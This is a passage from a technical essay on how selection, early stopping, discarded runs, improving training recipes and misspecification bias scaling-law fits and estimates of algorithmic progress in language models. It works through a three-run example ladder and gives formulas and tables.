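Such repeats are informative only if the seeds differ. Ajroldi and colleagues used the same data stream and initialisation seed for all runs unless they specified otherwise, which is common practice. If a particular data order tends to give better results than average at several model sizes, the noise in the third run is related to the noise in the first two, and even weak exogeneity can fail. A shift of the same size in every run would cancel out of $\delta$ and would not affect a rule based on the early slope, but a shift that changes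 with model size would not cancel. A simple way to look for such a shift would be to repeat the whole ladder with a different seed, using that seed for every run.

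## Allowing for best-of-many results, early stopping and discarded runs

When an early result decides only the size of the next run, the noise in each new run still averages zero at the moment the lab trains it. But if the lab checks a run's own result and keeps the run because its loss was low, the noise in the kept run averages below zero. Weak exogeneity then also fails, because $E[\varepsilon_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_i]$ is negative for the kept run. As a result, $X'\varepsilon$ no longer averages zero, and the fit can be biased even if the lab fixed every run size in advance. The ladder figures again follow from the running example's assumptions.

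### The lowest of several losses

Suppose a lab trains $k$ runs at one scale, identical except for the seed, and keeps the lowest log loss. On average, the lowest of $k$ independent normal draws lies $m_k\sigma$ below their mean, with

$$m_k = k\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,\phi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{k-1}\,dz,$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution.

| Runs tried, $k$ | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
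|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $m_k$ | 0 | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.42 | 1.77 | 2.34 | 2.83 |

The first few extra runs cause most of the bias. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2019) cites the standard result that $m_k$ grows like $\sqrt{2\ln k}$, but this is a third too high at $k = 16$, so the exact values are better for searches of ordinary size.

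Labs can afford many small runs and few large ones. Let the ladder keep the best of 16 runs at $x = 0$, the best of 4 at $x = 1$ and a single run at $x = 2$. The noise in the three retained results then averages $-1.766\sigma$, $-1.029\sigma$ and 0. For these sizes the slope is half the difference between the last result and the first, so

$$E[\hat b] - b = \frac{0 + 1.766\sigma}{2} \approx 0.88\sigma$$

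per decade. The fitted slope is too flat because the small models look better than they are. At the target, $x = 8$, the weights from the original three-run ladder give

$$\tfrac{19}{6}(1.766\sigma) - \tfrac13(1.029\sigma) \approx 5.25\sigma.$$

With $\sigma = 0.005$, the predicted loss is 2.7% too high, nearly seven times the error from choosing the third run's size from the early slope. Even with the lowest noise measured so far, $\sigma = 0.0009$, the error is 0.5%, which is about the effect of a 10% change in compute if $\gamma = 0.05$.

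Selecting runs for the ladder also makes its prediction more repeatable. The standard deviation of the prediction falls from $5.0\sigma$ to $4.2\sigma$ because the lowest of 16 draws varies less than a single draw. A lab that repeated the whole exercise would get predictions that agree more closely, and might mistake this agreement for accuracy.

Adding scales doesn't reduce this bias if the number of tries keeps shrinking in the same way. With extra results at $x = 0.5$ (best of 8) and $x = 1.5$ (best of 2), the slope is still $0.88\sigma$ too flat and the prediction still $5.2\sigma$ too high. The bias from choosing run sizes, by contrast, usually fades as data accumulate.

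If the lab keeps the best of the same number of runs at every scale, each result is too low by the same $m_k\sigma$, which shifts the level of the fit but doesn't bias its slope. Lourie and colleagues used equal numbers of configurations in this way. With the best of 16 at every scale, the prediction is correct for the best of 16 runs at the target but $1.77\sigma$ too low for a single run, and no lab is likely to train 16 runs at $10^{26}$ FLOP. The slope stays unbiased only if the noise is also equal across scales. If the smallest runs are twice as noisy as the others, keeping the best of 16 at every scale flattens the slope by $0.88\sigma$, just as the unequal search did.

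Limited budgets lead labs to tune some runs more thoroughly than others. For *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), the researchers considered a full grid search at every setting too expensive, so they tuned models of 124 and 720 million parameters at one training length each and kept those settings for longer runs. They also used results from smaller models to narrow the search for larger ones. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned hyperparameters one at a time until nothing improved, for models of up to about 0.5 billion parameters, and extrapolated the best settings to 1.2 billion. Their comparison of optimisers is fairly safe from this bias because luck affects the results for each optimiser by a similar amount. A scaling law fitted to one optimiser's best losses across all the sizes would not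 have that protection.

The *LayerRoPE* sweeps also tried fewer learning rates as the models grew. If all the rates had been equally good, and training tokens had grown in proportion to parameters, this alone would flatten a slope fitted to the best losses by about $0.55\sigma$ per decade of compute.

### Telling luck from better tuning

Assuming that all settings are equally good is a worst case, since a search also finds settings that really are better. The log loss at setting $j$ is $\theta_j + \varepsilon_j$, where $\theta_j is its average over seeds and $\varepsilon_j$ is the deviation from that average. If the lab picks setting $s$, the recorded log loss is $\theta_s + \varepsilon_s$. The lab will keep the gain from a low $\theta_s$ when it uses the setting again, but it can't expect to repeat a low $\varepsilon_s$, which is due to luck.

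Suppose the $\theta_j$ are themselves normal with standard deviation $\tau$. The lowest of $k$ results then lies $m_k\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}$ below the average setting, and the total divides in proportion to the variances:

$$\text{luck} = \frac{m_k\,\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}}, \qquad \text{gain} = \frac{m_k\,\tau^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}}.$$

For $k = 16$ and $\tau = \sigma$, luck and gain are both $1.25\sigma$. With $\tau = 2\sigma$, luck falls to $0.79\sigma$ and gain rises to $3.16\sigma$. Seeds have less influence on which setting wins when the settings differ more.

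Gains from tuning can easily exceed the noise, so skipping tuning to avoid selection bias would usually be a mistake. Wen and colleagues found that tuning only the learning rate in a widely used recipe for a 100-million-parameter model could make training up to twice as fast, measured by the tokens needed to reach a given loss. If $\gamma = 0.05$, doubling compute lowers $\ln L$ by 0.035, or $7\sigma$ in the running example, whereas luck among 16 settings can contribute at most $1.77\sigma$.

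To separate the two, the lab can retrain the chosen setting with a fresh seed. The new noise played no part in the choice, so the new loss equals $\theta_s$ on average. The new loss minus the old loss estimates the luck, and any remaining advantage over the other settings is real. Deng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On Post-selection Inference in A/B Testing*, used the same logic on 1,026 online experiments. They split each experiment's users at random into two halves, kept the 168 experiments whose first half showed a significant effect ($p < 0.1$), and compared the effects in the two halves. The first-half effects were exaggerated in both directions, and more so in smaller experiments.

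One new run per scale is too noisy to measure accurately how much selection lowered the loss, but it is enough to remove the bias from the fit. In the example, this takes one new run at $x = 0$ and one at $x = 1$, the scales that need the least compute. The bias is removed only if the new losses replace the selected ones. Averaging the old and new losses leaves half the bias, and keeping the lower of the two gives the best of 17 runs instead of 16, which is slightly more biased.

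Rerunning with a fresh seed doesn't correct for unequal tuning. Suppose $\tau = 2\sigma$ and the lab gives its one large run an average setting. The slope fitted to the best losses is then $1.97\sigma$ too flat, and luck accounts for $0.39\sigma$ of that. The other $1.58\sigma$ remains however many times the runs are repeated, because the small models really did have better settings.

The check can also support the original result. *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026), a study of a new architecture, reran a winning 5.5-million-parameter design with five initialisation seeds. The mean perplexity was 13.85, with a standard deviation of 0.046, and the seed used for the earlier result was the worst of the five at 13.90. The researchers concluded that the earlier result was conservative, not lucky. This is reasonable evidence about the initial weights, although any one seed has a one-in-five chance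 of coming last. All five runs used the same data seed, so they could not reveal luck in the data order.

Many labs also use one seed for every setting in a sweep. Noise that all the settings share cannot affect which one scores best, so if their noise has correlation $\rho$, the part of the best result that is due to luck is multiplied by $\sqrt{1 - \rho}$. The reduction is probably small, because a slight disturbance to training seems enough to cause most of the variation between runs, as *Pre-training under infinite compute* noted.

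The noise can differ between settings too. *Straight to Zero* (2025), a study of learning-rate schedules, found nearly identical losses across five seeds per setting at 111 million parameters, except at the highest learning rates with no decay, where some runs had loss spikes and never fully recovered. Such runs are seldom the best in a search, so including them when estimating $\sigma$ would overstate how much luck contributed to the best result.

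Instead of retraining, one can use all the runs to estimate the best loss. Ajroldi and colleagues fitted a quadratic surface in learning rate and batch size, which has six coefficients, to each sweep to locate the best settings. The loss at the surface's minimum could also replace the lowest raw loss in the scaling-law fit. With 15 runs, the variance of the fitted values averages $6/15$ of a single run's, so luck would lower the selected loss much less, provided the true surface is close to quadratic.

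In *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz*, Zhang, Wen and Ma (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to the lowest-loss run at each combination of model size and amount of data. They then trained a language model to use each run's full configuration to predict the gap between its loss and that curve. Luck in the lowest-loss runs makes the curve too low, but it also makes the average gap larger. Adding the predicted gap to the curve can therefore correct the bias, which remains if the curve is used alone.

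In a simpler experiment, Li and colleagues fitted one scaling law to the runs with the best learning rate for each combination of model size and amount of data, and another to the runs at all learning rates. To their surprise, the two laws were very similar. This could be because choosing the best rate lowered the losses by about the same amount at every scale, but they didn't test that explanation.

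### Stopping after a disappointing result

Now suppose the lab keeps every run but uses the early slope to decide whether to continue. It trains runs at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$. If the measured slope is flatter than the true $b$, it stops and extrapolates from those two runs. Otherwise it trains a third run at $x = 4$.

In a ladder that stops, the slope error is $\delta$, which averages $+1.13\sigma$ when it is positive. The ladders that continue are the ones that jumped to $x = 4$ under the earlier rule for choosing run sizes. The distant third run shrinks their average slope error from $-1.13\sigma$ to $-0.065\sigma$.

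| Ladders | Share | Bias in slope, per decade | Bias in predicted log loss at $x = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped after two runs | 1/2 | $+1.13\sigma$ | $+8.46\sigma$ |
| Continued to $x = 4$ | 1/2 | $-0.065\sigma$ | $-0.41\sigma$ |
| All | 1 | $+0.53\sigma$ | $+4.03\sigma$ |

The last row gives the marginal bias, which is the bias as defined so far, averaged over all repetitions of the study. The other two rows give conditional biases, each averaged only over the repetitions with a particular outcome. The marginal bias is the average of the conditional biases, weighted by how often each outcome occurs. Here it doesn't describe any actual ladder well, since about half the ladders have a large positive error on average and the rest have almost none.

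As with the rule for choosing run sizes, the marginal figure describes the lab's procedure, while a reader with one finished three-run ladder needs the conditional figure, which is small here. Subtracting the marginal $0.53\sigma$ from the slope of a continued ladder would change an error of $-0.065\sigma$ to about $-0.60\sigma$, nine times as large. If the lab had instead stopped when the slope was steep, all the signs in the table would reverse.

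In a 2019 paper, Shin and colleagues studied whether such biases make averages too high or too low in bandit experiments, the kind that Nie and colleagues analysed, in which each option is called an arm. They separate three decisions that can depend on the data: which arm to sample next, when to stop, and which arm to report. They call a rule optimistic if higher values from an arm make the experimenter sample it more, stop sooner or be more likely to report it. Optimistic sampling alone makes the averages too low, while optimism only in stopping or only in choosing which arm to report makes them too high. When all three are optimistic, the bias can go either way.

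For this reason Shin and colleagues call the negative-bias result of Nie and colleagues misleading for practitioners: it holds for an arm and a time fixed in advance, and people usually ask about the arm that won. One of their examples needs no competition between arms at all. Draw from a source that succeeds half the time and stop at the first success. The observed success rate averages 0.69, because a lucky first draw ends the experiment at 100% and unlucky draws only delay the end. For an arm with average $\hat\mu$ after $N$ observations, they show that

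$$E[\hat\mu] - \mu = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\mu, N)}{E[N]},$$

so the average is too low if it tends to be higher when $N$ is larger, and too high if it tends to be lower.

*On conditional versus marginal bias in multi-armed bandits* (Shin, Rinaldo and Ramdas, 2020) covers the conditional case. For any outcome $C$, the quantity $\mathbf{1}(C)/N$ is $1/N$ if $C$ happens and zero if it doesn't. The arm's average is too high given $C$ if raising any single observation of the arm, with everything else fixed, can only raise this quantity. The average is too low if raising an observation can only lower the quantity.

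The paper's leading example is a company that tests prototypes of an online service and promotes one as soon as its average revenue crosses a boundary. The recorded averages are too high over all tests but too low among rejected prototypes. A manager who knew only about the overall bias might wrongly conclude that the rejected prototypes are even worse than they look. The paper's 100,000 simulated tests confirm the direction of both biases.

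Sequential halving, another procedure in the paper, resembles a common hyperparameter search that tests all the candidates, drops the worse half, gives the survivors more runs, and repeats. Each candidate's average score is biased downward overall and when the candidate loses, but upward when it wins. If a lab runs more seeds for the survivors in this way and records losses, where lower is better, the biases reverse. The winner's recorded loss is then too low, so the winner needs a run with a fresh seed before it enters a fit.

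These theorems concern averages at one scale, so they don't give the sign of the bias in a fitted slope. That has to come from the ladder calculation. But what is known about the shape of the estimate's distribution also applies to fitted slopes. Lecture notes from the LTCC, a London centre for doctoral teaching in mathematics, show that after a clinical trial with planned early looks at the data, the usual estimate has a distribution with a peak for each possible stopping stage. An error bar that assumes a single bell curve can therefore be wrong even after the lab has subtracted the bias.

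### Which runs a lab can safely leave out

Leaving out a run causes no selection bias if, among runs of the same size, the decision to leave it out is independent of the noise in its final loss. The simplest way to guarantee this is to use a rule that anyone could apply without seeing the loss.

Several documented exclusions are of this kind. Ajroldi and colleagues left out combinations of batch size and data budget for which the learning-rate warmup would have lasted more than 30% of training. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which reports on a training run of 400 billion tokens, fits a power law to the loss within the run but leaves out the first 5 billion tokens, which covered the warmup and the initial increase in batch size. The survey by Li and colleagues lists two studies that exclude early checkpoints. Like dropping the smallest models, these exclusions are harmless if the researchers chose the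 cut-off beforehand, but not if they moved it until the line looked straight.

The surveyed study that removed outliers dropped points that performed badly because the models had too many parameters or repeated their data too often. Excluding every run above a repetition limit set in advance would be safe, but excluding only the heavily repeated runs that did badly would keep the lucky ones.

Diverged runs are harder to classify. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) added noise to the training text and repeated each experiment with 20 seeds. It counts a run as diverged if its loss stays more than 0.5 above its previous minimum for at least 600 consecutive steps, so a run that spikes and quickly recovers is kept. This explicit rule is much better than judging each curve by eye, but whether a run diverges still depends on the seed. In one set of four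 runs that differed only by seed, two diverged and two didn't.

Excluding diverged runs makes sense if the lab wants to predict the loss of a run that doesn't diverge. It should then apply the same rule at every scale and report the failure rate separately. The rule biases the fit when it also removes runs that are merely poor, and removes more of them at one end of the ladder. Larger models in the study were more sensitive to noisy data, so the excluded share can easily grow with scale. Suppose a lab discards and reruns the worst quarter of results at $x = 2$ and nothing elsewhere. The retained noise there averages $-0.42\sigma$, and the prediction at $x = 8$ comes out $1.6\sigma$ too low, whereas the best-of-many ladder's prediction was too high.

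Zhang and colleagues excluded unstable, non-converged and accidentally terminated runs. Their Chinchilla baseline is fitted only to the lowest loss at each model size and data budget, so removing a run with a high final loss doesn't affect the fit if a better run remains at the same size and budget. The exclusions do change the training data for their language model, which includes all the remaining runs.

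A restart is harmless if it only continues the same computation. The *OPEN-1B* run had seven segments, each resumed from the latest checkpoint, and the researchers compared hashes of the repeated steps to confirm that both segments had computed the same thing. The restarts added no new noise, and nobody chose between outcomes.

Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint because of a loss spike is a form of selection within a run. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, 69% of the spike episodes in the first training phase of the 375-billion-parameter flagship, and 35% in the second, were on branches that the team later discarded. The surviving loss curve is therefore smoother than the training was. If every run in a ladder and the target run follow the same rollback policy, the law describes training under that policy. If only the most expensive runs are rolled back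 after spikes, their losses are lower for a reason unrelated to scale. The lab also has to decide whether $x$ includes the compute spent on discarded branches, and apply that choice to every run.

Removing points because they miss the trend is the most dangerous exclusion, since the decision depends on the gap that the fit is supposed to measure. With the planned ladder at $x = 0$, 1 and 2, a lab might discard the third run as a failure if its loss lies above the line through the first two. This happens half the time, and predictions from the remaining two runs are then $7.5\sigma$ too low on average. Averaged over all ladders, including those that keep the third run, the prediction is $3.7\sigma$ too low.

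A mechanical rule for choosing which points to fit can still distort the results. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (2020) used such a rule to avoid bias in deciding where a power law broke down. It fitted a circle to the first $n$ points on logarithmic axes and chose the $n$ that gave the largest radius, which it describes as the "most linear" set. The rule removes personal judgment, but the choice of $n$ still depends on the losses. If the true line is straight and the noise is symmetric, the rule treats upward and downward bends alike and leaves the slope unbiased. However, the chosen points will lie closer to a line than points with that much noise normally would, so the residuals and error bars will be too small.

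The same caution applies to *Scaling Remote Sensing Foundation Models* (2025), which excluded runs that had failed to optimise, fitted a law to three data scales and reported $R^2 = 0.941$ for the remaining runs. The paper describes a plan to rerun the failed configurations with other seeds to see whether the results match the law. This would be a useful test if the fit included every new loss, whatever its value, but the law could not fail if reruns counted as successful only when they matched it.

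Labs can also discard whole ladders by not publishing them. Suppose a lab completes the ladder at $x = 0$, 1 and 2 and publishes it only if the fitted slope is steeper than the true slope. On average, the published slopes are $0.56\sigma$ per decade too steep and the predictions are $3.9\sigma$ too low. If the lab instead follows the stopping rule above and publishes every ladder that continues, the published predictions are only $0.41\sigma$ too low. Nobody knows how common either practice is. Most papers in the survey by Li and colleagues provide neither scores nor checkpoints for the work they describe, and unpublished ladders leave no public record.

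## Separating the effect of compute from improvements in the recipe

A lab usually finds improvements in its small runs, such as a better data mixture or a more stable optimiser, and uses them in the next, larger run. That run then has a lower loss because of both the extra compute and the better recipe. Fitting a scaling law in compute alone misattributes the recipe's gain to compute, because a single slope has to describe both effects. This is called confounding, since the recipe changes along with scale. The recipe's gain is real, unlike an apparent gain from luck in a hyperparameter search.

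### The ladder with an improving recipe

Let $r_i$ be the effect of the recipe on the log loss of run $i$, measured against the first run's recipe. The runs are at $x = 0$, 1 and 2, and each new recipe lowers the log loss by 0.01, so $r$ is 0, $-0.01$ and $-0.02$. Then

$$y_i = a + b x_i + r_i + \varepsilon_i = a + (b - 0.01)\,x_i + \varepsilon_i .$$

Least squares gives an unbiased estimate of $b - 0.01$, which is 0.01 per decade steeper than the effect of compute. At $x = 8$ the prediction averages $a + 8b - 0.08$. If the lab keeps its last recipe, the true value there is $a + 8b - 0.02$, so the prediction is 0.06 too low. With $\gamma = 0.05$, the lab would need 3.3 times the planned compute to reach the loss it expected.

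With $\sigma = 0.005$ this error is $12\sigma$, more than twice the error from the ladder that kept the best of 16, 4 and 1 runs. It doesn't depend on $\sigma$, so a hundred seeds per run would shrink the error bars but leave the error at 0.06. Adding more sizes doesn't help either if each one includes its share of the recipe gains. The residuals don't reveal the error, because the points still lie along a straight line.

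A fit on compute alone leaves the recipe effect in the error term. The error then averages $-0.01x_i$ at size $x_i$, so even weak exogeneity fails. This bias doesn't require feedback. A lab that took all its improvements from other people's papers would get the same bias, as long as its later runs were larger.

Recipe gains are rarely so even. In general, if the target run has recipe effect $r^*$, the average error at the target is

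$$\sum_i w_i\,(r_i - r^*),$$

because the weights sum to 1. A run with the same recipe as the target contributes nothing. In the example, the first run has a recipe 0.02 worse than the target's and a weight of $-19/6$, so it contributes $-0.063$, while the second contributes only $+0.003$. Almost all the damage comes from the oldest and smallest run, which is also the cheapest to repeat.

The steeper slope is the right one to use if the lab expects recipe gains to continue at the same pace. If the recipe gains another 0.01 for each decade up to $x = 8$, the true value is $a + 8b - 0.08$, exactly as predicted. This is a forecast of scaling and research combined, and it assumes six more improvements based on only two. It also assumes a constant gain per decade of compute, whereas research gains depend on time and effort. A lab that found one improvement between successive runs and now jumps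 straight from $x = 2$ to $x = 8$ will probably have only one more to use, so its prediction will still be 0.05 too low. The steeper slope is also unsuitable for deciding whether to spend money on compute or on research.

### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Studies of algorithmic progress also have to separate the effects of compute and recipe, because they estimate how fast better recipes reduce the compute needed for a given performance. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula to about 231 published models from 2012 to 2023, evaluated on three standard collections of text. Their version assumes that a parameter or a token becomes more effective by a constant percentage each year. They estimated that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3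 months. The progress from 2014 to 2023 would be equivalent to using as much as 22,000 times more compute. They warned that algorithms had improved while scale increased, which made the two contributions hard to separate.

In that model, every lab in a given year has an equally good recipe. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, drops this assumption. He argues that labs choose their scale after seeing how good their algorithms are, for example in smaller experiments, so the two are likely to be correlated even within a year. To work out the consequences he keeps only the data term of the formula and ignores the irreducible loss:

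$$\ln L = \ln B - \beta \ln D - \beta_{\text{year}} Y - \beta q .$$

Here $Y$ is the year of publication, counted from a reference year, and $q$ is how far a lab's recipe is ahead of the trend for its year. A recipe with $q = \ln 2$ has the same effect as doubling the data. The true rate of progress is $g = \beta_{\text{year}}/\beta$. Nobody observes $q$, so the fit leaves it out.

Let $h$ be the yearly growth of $\ln D$ along its trend, $V$ the variance of $\ln D$ around that trend, and $k = \mathrm{Cov}(\ln D, q)/V$. In a large sample, Whitfill's results amount to

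$$\hat\beta \to \beta(1 + k), \qquad \hat g \to \frac{g - hk}{1 + k}.$$

His theorem shows that the bias in the estimated rate of progress has the opposite sign to $k$, provided that datasets have grown over time, $\beta$ and $\beta_{\text{year}}$ are positive, and $k$ is above $-1$. In the ladder's case, $k$ is positive and better recipes go with more data, so the fit overestimates the data exponent and underestimates algorithmic progress. A negative $k$ reverses both errors.

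Whitfill argues that the correlation between dataset size and algorithm quality could be positive or negative. It could be positive because good data engineering tends to come with algorithmic skill, so firms with the largest datasets may also have the best algorithms. It could be negative because a firm with much better algorithms might already have the leading model with a modest dataset, and if it only wants to lead, it has no reason to scale further. He doesn't claim to know which effect is larger.

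To see how much this could matter, Whitfill simulated losses using the actual dataset sizes and years from Ho and colleagues. He set true progress at 45% a year and ran 1,000 simulations for each of several correlations between $q$ and $\ln D$. The fit gave 16.5% a year at a correlation of 0.5, and 93% at $-0.5$. These figures depend on how much recipes differ within a year, which Whitfill had to assume, and he warns against taking them too seriously. Solving the formula above for his two results gives $k \approx \pm 0.25$ and $h \approx 0.95$. An error of a quarter in the exponent can therefore change the estimated rate of progress by a factor of two or more.

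### The ninefold gap in the exponents

Whitfill also tentatively estimates the size of the bias. Fixed-recipe experiments by Hoffmann and colleagues, and a later re-analysis, put $\beta$ at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimated 0.04. If the lower estimate is about nine times too small, dividing $\beta_{\text{year}}$ by it would overstate progress about ninefold. Whitfill calls this "very much a first-pass argument", since the studies could differ for many reasons besides selection.

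His formula suggests that selection can't explain the whole gap. The ninefold figure corrects only the exponent, but the same selection would also distort $\beta_{\text{year}}$. For selection to lower the exponent from 0.37 to 0.04, $k$ must be $-0.89$. With $h = 0.95$ and the rate of about 0.9 log points a year that Ho and colleagues found for data efficiency, true progress would then be about $-0.75$ a year, meaning that recipes would have been getting rapidly worse. If recipes did not get worse, selection can at most have halved the exponent. This bound is rough because the simplified model's only input is data.

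Ho and colleagues noticed the gap and attributed it mainly to the range of their data. About 80% of their models with known compute lie between $4 \times 10^{17}$ and $10^{22}$ FLOP, where the Chinchilla law and an earlier law with a much smaller exponent have similar slopes, so it is hard to distinguish the two laws using these data. They also considered whether the gap arose because their main model leaves out the irreducible loss, but gave this explanation little weight because adding the term barely changed the exponents.

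The irreducible loss may matter more than that. An exponent of 0.37 describes only the part of the loss that more data can remove, while 0.04 describes the whole loss. If that part were a tenth of the total, its exponent of 0.37 would look like 0.037 for the whole loss. Ho and colleagues say their data determine the irreducible loss poorly, so their check can't rule this out.

Anson Ho, the paper's first author, described the criticism as potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026).

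Whitfill adds in a footnote that the experiments behind the 0.37 leave "no possibility of selection bias", because they keep algorithms fixed. He is right about the bias he is discussing, confounding by recipe, because every $r_i$ is then the same. But a fixed recipe alone does not make a fit unbiased. Researchers can still choose the next size from the last result, stop early, or, as Hoffmann and colleagues did, keep the lowest of several losses. In the running example, choosing the third run's size from the early slope biases the slope by about 0.0006 per decade, and the unequal best-of-many search biases it by 0.0044, compared with 0.01 for the improving recipe. Biases of this size could not turn 0.04 into 0.37, so Whitfill's comparison holds.

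### Newer estimates

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) contains a real example of the ladder's error. The study combines benchmark results into one capability score and estimates how that score rises with training compute. One version of the analysis estimates the compute slope within families of related models. Another fits a single slope to all models with known compute, and the researchers expected this slope to be too steep because newer recipes reach the same performance with less compute. The single-slope version estimates algorithmic progress at 3.5× a year, compared with 6× for the within-family version. The within-family estimate has a much wider interval because each family has only about five models, so choosing the estimate with the narrower interval would mean choosing the more confounded one.

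Experiments can avoid the problem by retraining models with old recipes. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared modern transformers with older ones and with LSTMs, a type of recurrent network that preceded the transformer. Their models had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters. At the smallest scale, all the changes they tested reduced the compute needed by only 7.9×. But the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, from 7.9× at one loss threshold to 29× at a lower one. When they extrapolated to the compute of 2023 and added estimates from the literature, the total gain was 3,360×, or about 2.1× a year. The switch from LSTMs to transformers and the Chinchilla rule for balancing parameters and data account for 88% of that gain on a log scale.

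The extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude and depends on the LSTM's exponent. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that much better hyperparameters might exist for the older designs, which would shrink the gap. But if their main result holds, much of the transformer's gain needs both the new architecture and the additional compute, so there is no unique way to divide the gain between them. The measured rate of improvement then also depends on the baseline. Their projected series of growing mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the network for each token, improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs and not at all relative to ordinary transformers.

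*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) notes that historical estimates come from a period of rapid compute growth. Some of the gains they attribute to software may have been possible only because of that growth. If so, the estimates overstate how much progress more research effort would bring at fixed compute.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), the newest experiment, separates the effect of newer model recipes from that of newer datasets. The researchers trained combinations of one public model recipe and one public dataset from each year from 2019 to 2025, using up to $10^{19}$ FLOP. Measured by scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, newer model recipes improved compute efficiency by 1.24× a year, newer datasets by 1.51×, and both together by 1.57×. The experiment leaves out tokenisers, synthetic data and any gains that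 appear only at larger scales, and the researchers tuned little besides the learning rate.

The table's interval for Ho and colleagues is calculated from their halving times. The range for Tadepalli (2026), *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, is converted from log points. Tadepalli pooled four estimates, with most emphasis on the compute needed to run a model rather than to train it.

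| Source | Evidence | Efficiency gain per year | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Published models, text loss | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Published models, one slope for all | 3.5× | 2.6–4.8× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Published models, slopes within families | 6× | 2–50× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Retrained recipes, extrapolated to 2023 compute | 2.1× | none given |
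| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | Retrained recipes and datasets, up to $10^{19}$ FLOP | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× |
| Tadepalli | Pool of four estimates | 2.5× | 1.5–7.5× |
| Epoch AI | Anson Ho's best guess, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× |

The rows measure different things, so they can't simply be averaged. Still, the experiments make a ninefold overstatement unlikely. Dividing the log rate found by Ho and colleagues by nine leaves only about 1.12× a year, whereas retraining public recipes at small scale shows 1.57×, although on benchmark scores and over a later period. A smaller overstatement remains quite possible. The disagreement matters because uncertainty about efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in Tadepalli's model about whether AI research could become self-accelerating without more compute.

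### Reruns, offsets, randomisation and instruments

The most direct remedy is to rerun the old scales with the new recipe. In the ladder, new runs at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ replace the old ones in the fit. Together they use 11% as much compute as the run at $x = 2$. All three runs then share the target's recipe, so the slope is again $b$ on average, and the prediction has its original standard deviation of $5.0\sigma$. The lab should tune the recipe about equally well at every size, because unequal tuning would bias the slope again.

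The recipe has to be rerun as a whole. Measuring the gain from each change separately and adjusting the old losses by the product of the gains takes less compute, but it can overcorrect badly. Gundlach and colleagues found a combined gain of 7.9×, while the product of the separate gains was 21.7×. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, six years of model improvements gave a gain of 3.7× and data improvements gave 12×, a product of 44×, but together they gave only about 15×.

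The expense is more serious for frontier models. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which proposes metrics for companies to report, notes that accurate efficiency estimates could require a company to train extra systems it will never use in production. It suggests concentrating on post-training to reduce the cost, or accepting incomplete estimates from existing runs. Repeating runs is less expensive for a ladder, because the runs that most need repeating are the small ones.

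If reruns are impossible but several recipe versions already cover more than one scale, the fit can include one offset per version:

$$y_i = a_{v(i)} + b x_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $v(i)$ is the version used for run $i$. The slope then comes only from comparisons between runs with the same recipe, as in the within-family analysis of the Rosetta Stone study. The original ladder can't support this fit, since it has three runs and four unknowns. Adding the second recipe at $x = 0$ and the third at $x = 1$ would make it possible, with a standard deviation of $6.5\sigma$ at the target. Using the latest recipe for both extra runs costs the same and gives $5.0\sigma$, so offsets are mainly useful for data that someone else has already collected.

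Using a single offset also assumes that a new recipe shifts the line without changing its slope. Gundlach and colleagues found almost identical exponents for transformers with and without the post-2017 changes they tested, so an offset should work for similar refinements. It would fail for the switch from LSTMs to transformers, because each architecture needs its own slope.

Randomising the recipe across scales removes any systematic link between recipe and scale. If the lab assigns its three recipes to the three sizes at random, the slope error from the recipe averages zero over the possible assignments. In any one ladder, however, the error is 0.005 or 0.01 per decade in either direction. Across assignments, its standard deviation is 0.007, twice that from seed noise. Randomisation is therefore better suited to experiments with many runs. With only a few recipes, training each one at every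 size is more reliable, and *Pretraining progress is mostly data* comes close to this design. Both approaches require the lab to have all the recipes before it starts, so it can't use the ladder to develop them.

Studies of other people's models can't assign anything. Whitfill suggests that they look for an instrument, a variable $z$ that changes how much compute a lab uses but is otherwise unrelated to the quality of its recipe. The slope estimate is then

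$$\hat b = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(z, y)}{\mathrm{Cov}(z, x)},$$

which uses only the variation in compute that comes from $z$. He doesn't propose a particular instrument, and good ones are hard to find. A late delivery of chips might seem suitable, since it forces a lab to train a smaller model for reasons unrelated to its algorithms. But the delay also gives researchers more time to improve the recipe, and then the instrument is confounded as well.

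## Checking whether the formula holds where the runs were placed

Even if a lab trains every size with the same recipe, the fitted slope can depend on which sizes it chose. This happens when the fitted formula doesn't match the true relationship, a problem called misspecification. Least squares then finds the curve of the chosen form that is closest to the truth over the sampled sizes, and that curve is generally different for different sizes. The choice of sizes therefore changes what the lab is estimating, even if the runs have no noise.

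### A straight line through a curve with a floor

Suppose the true law is

$$L = 1.7 + 10^{-0.15x},$$

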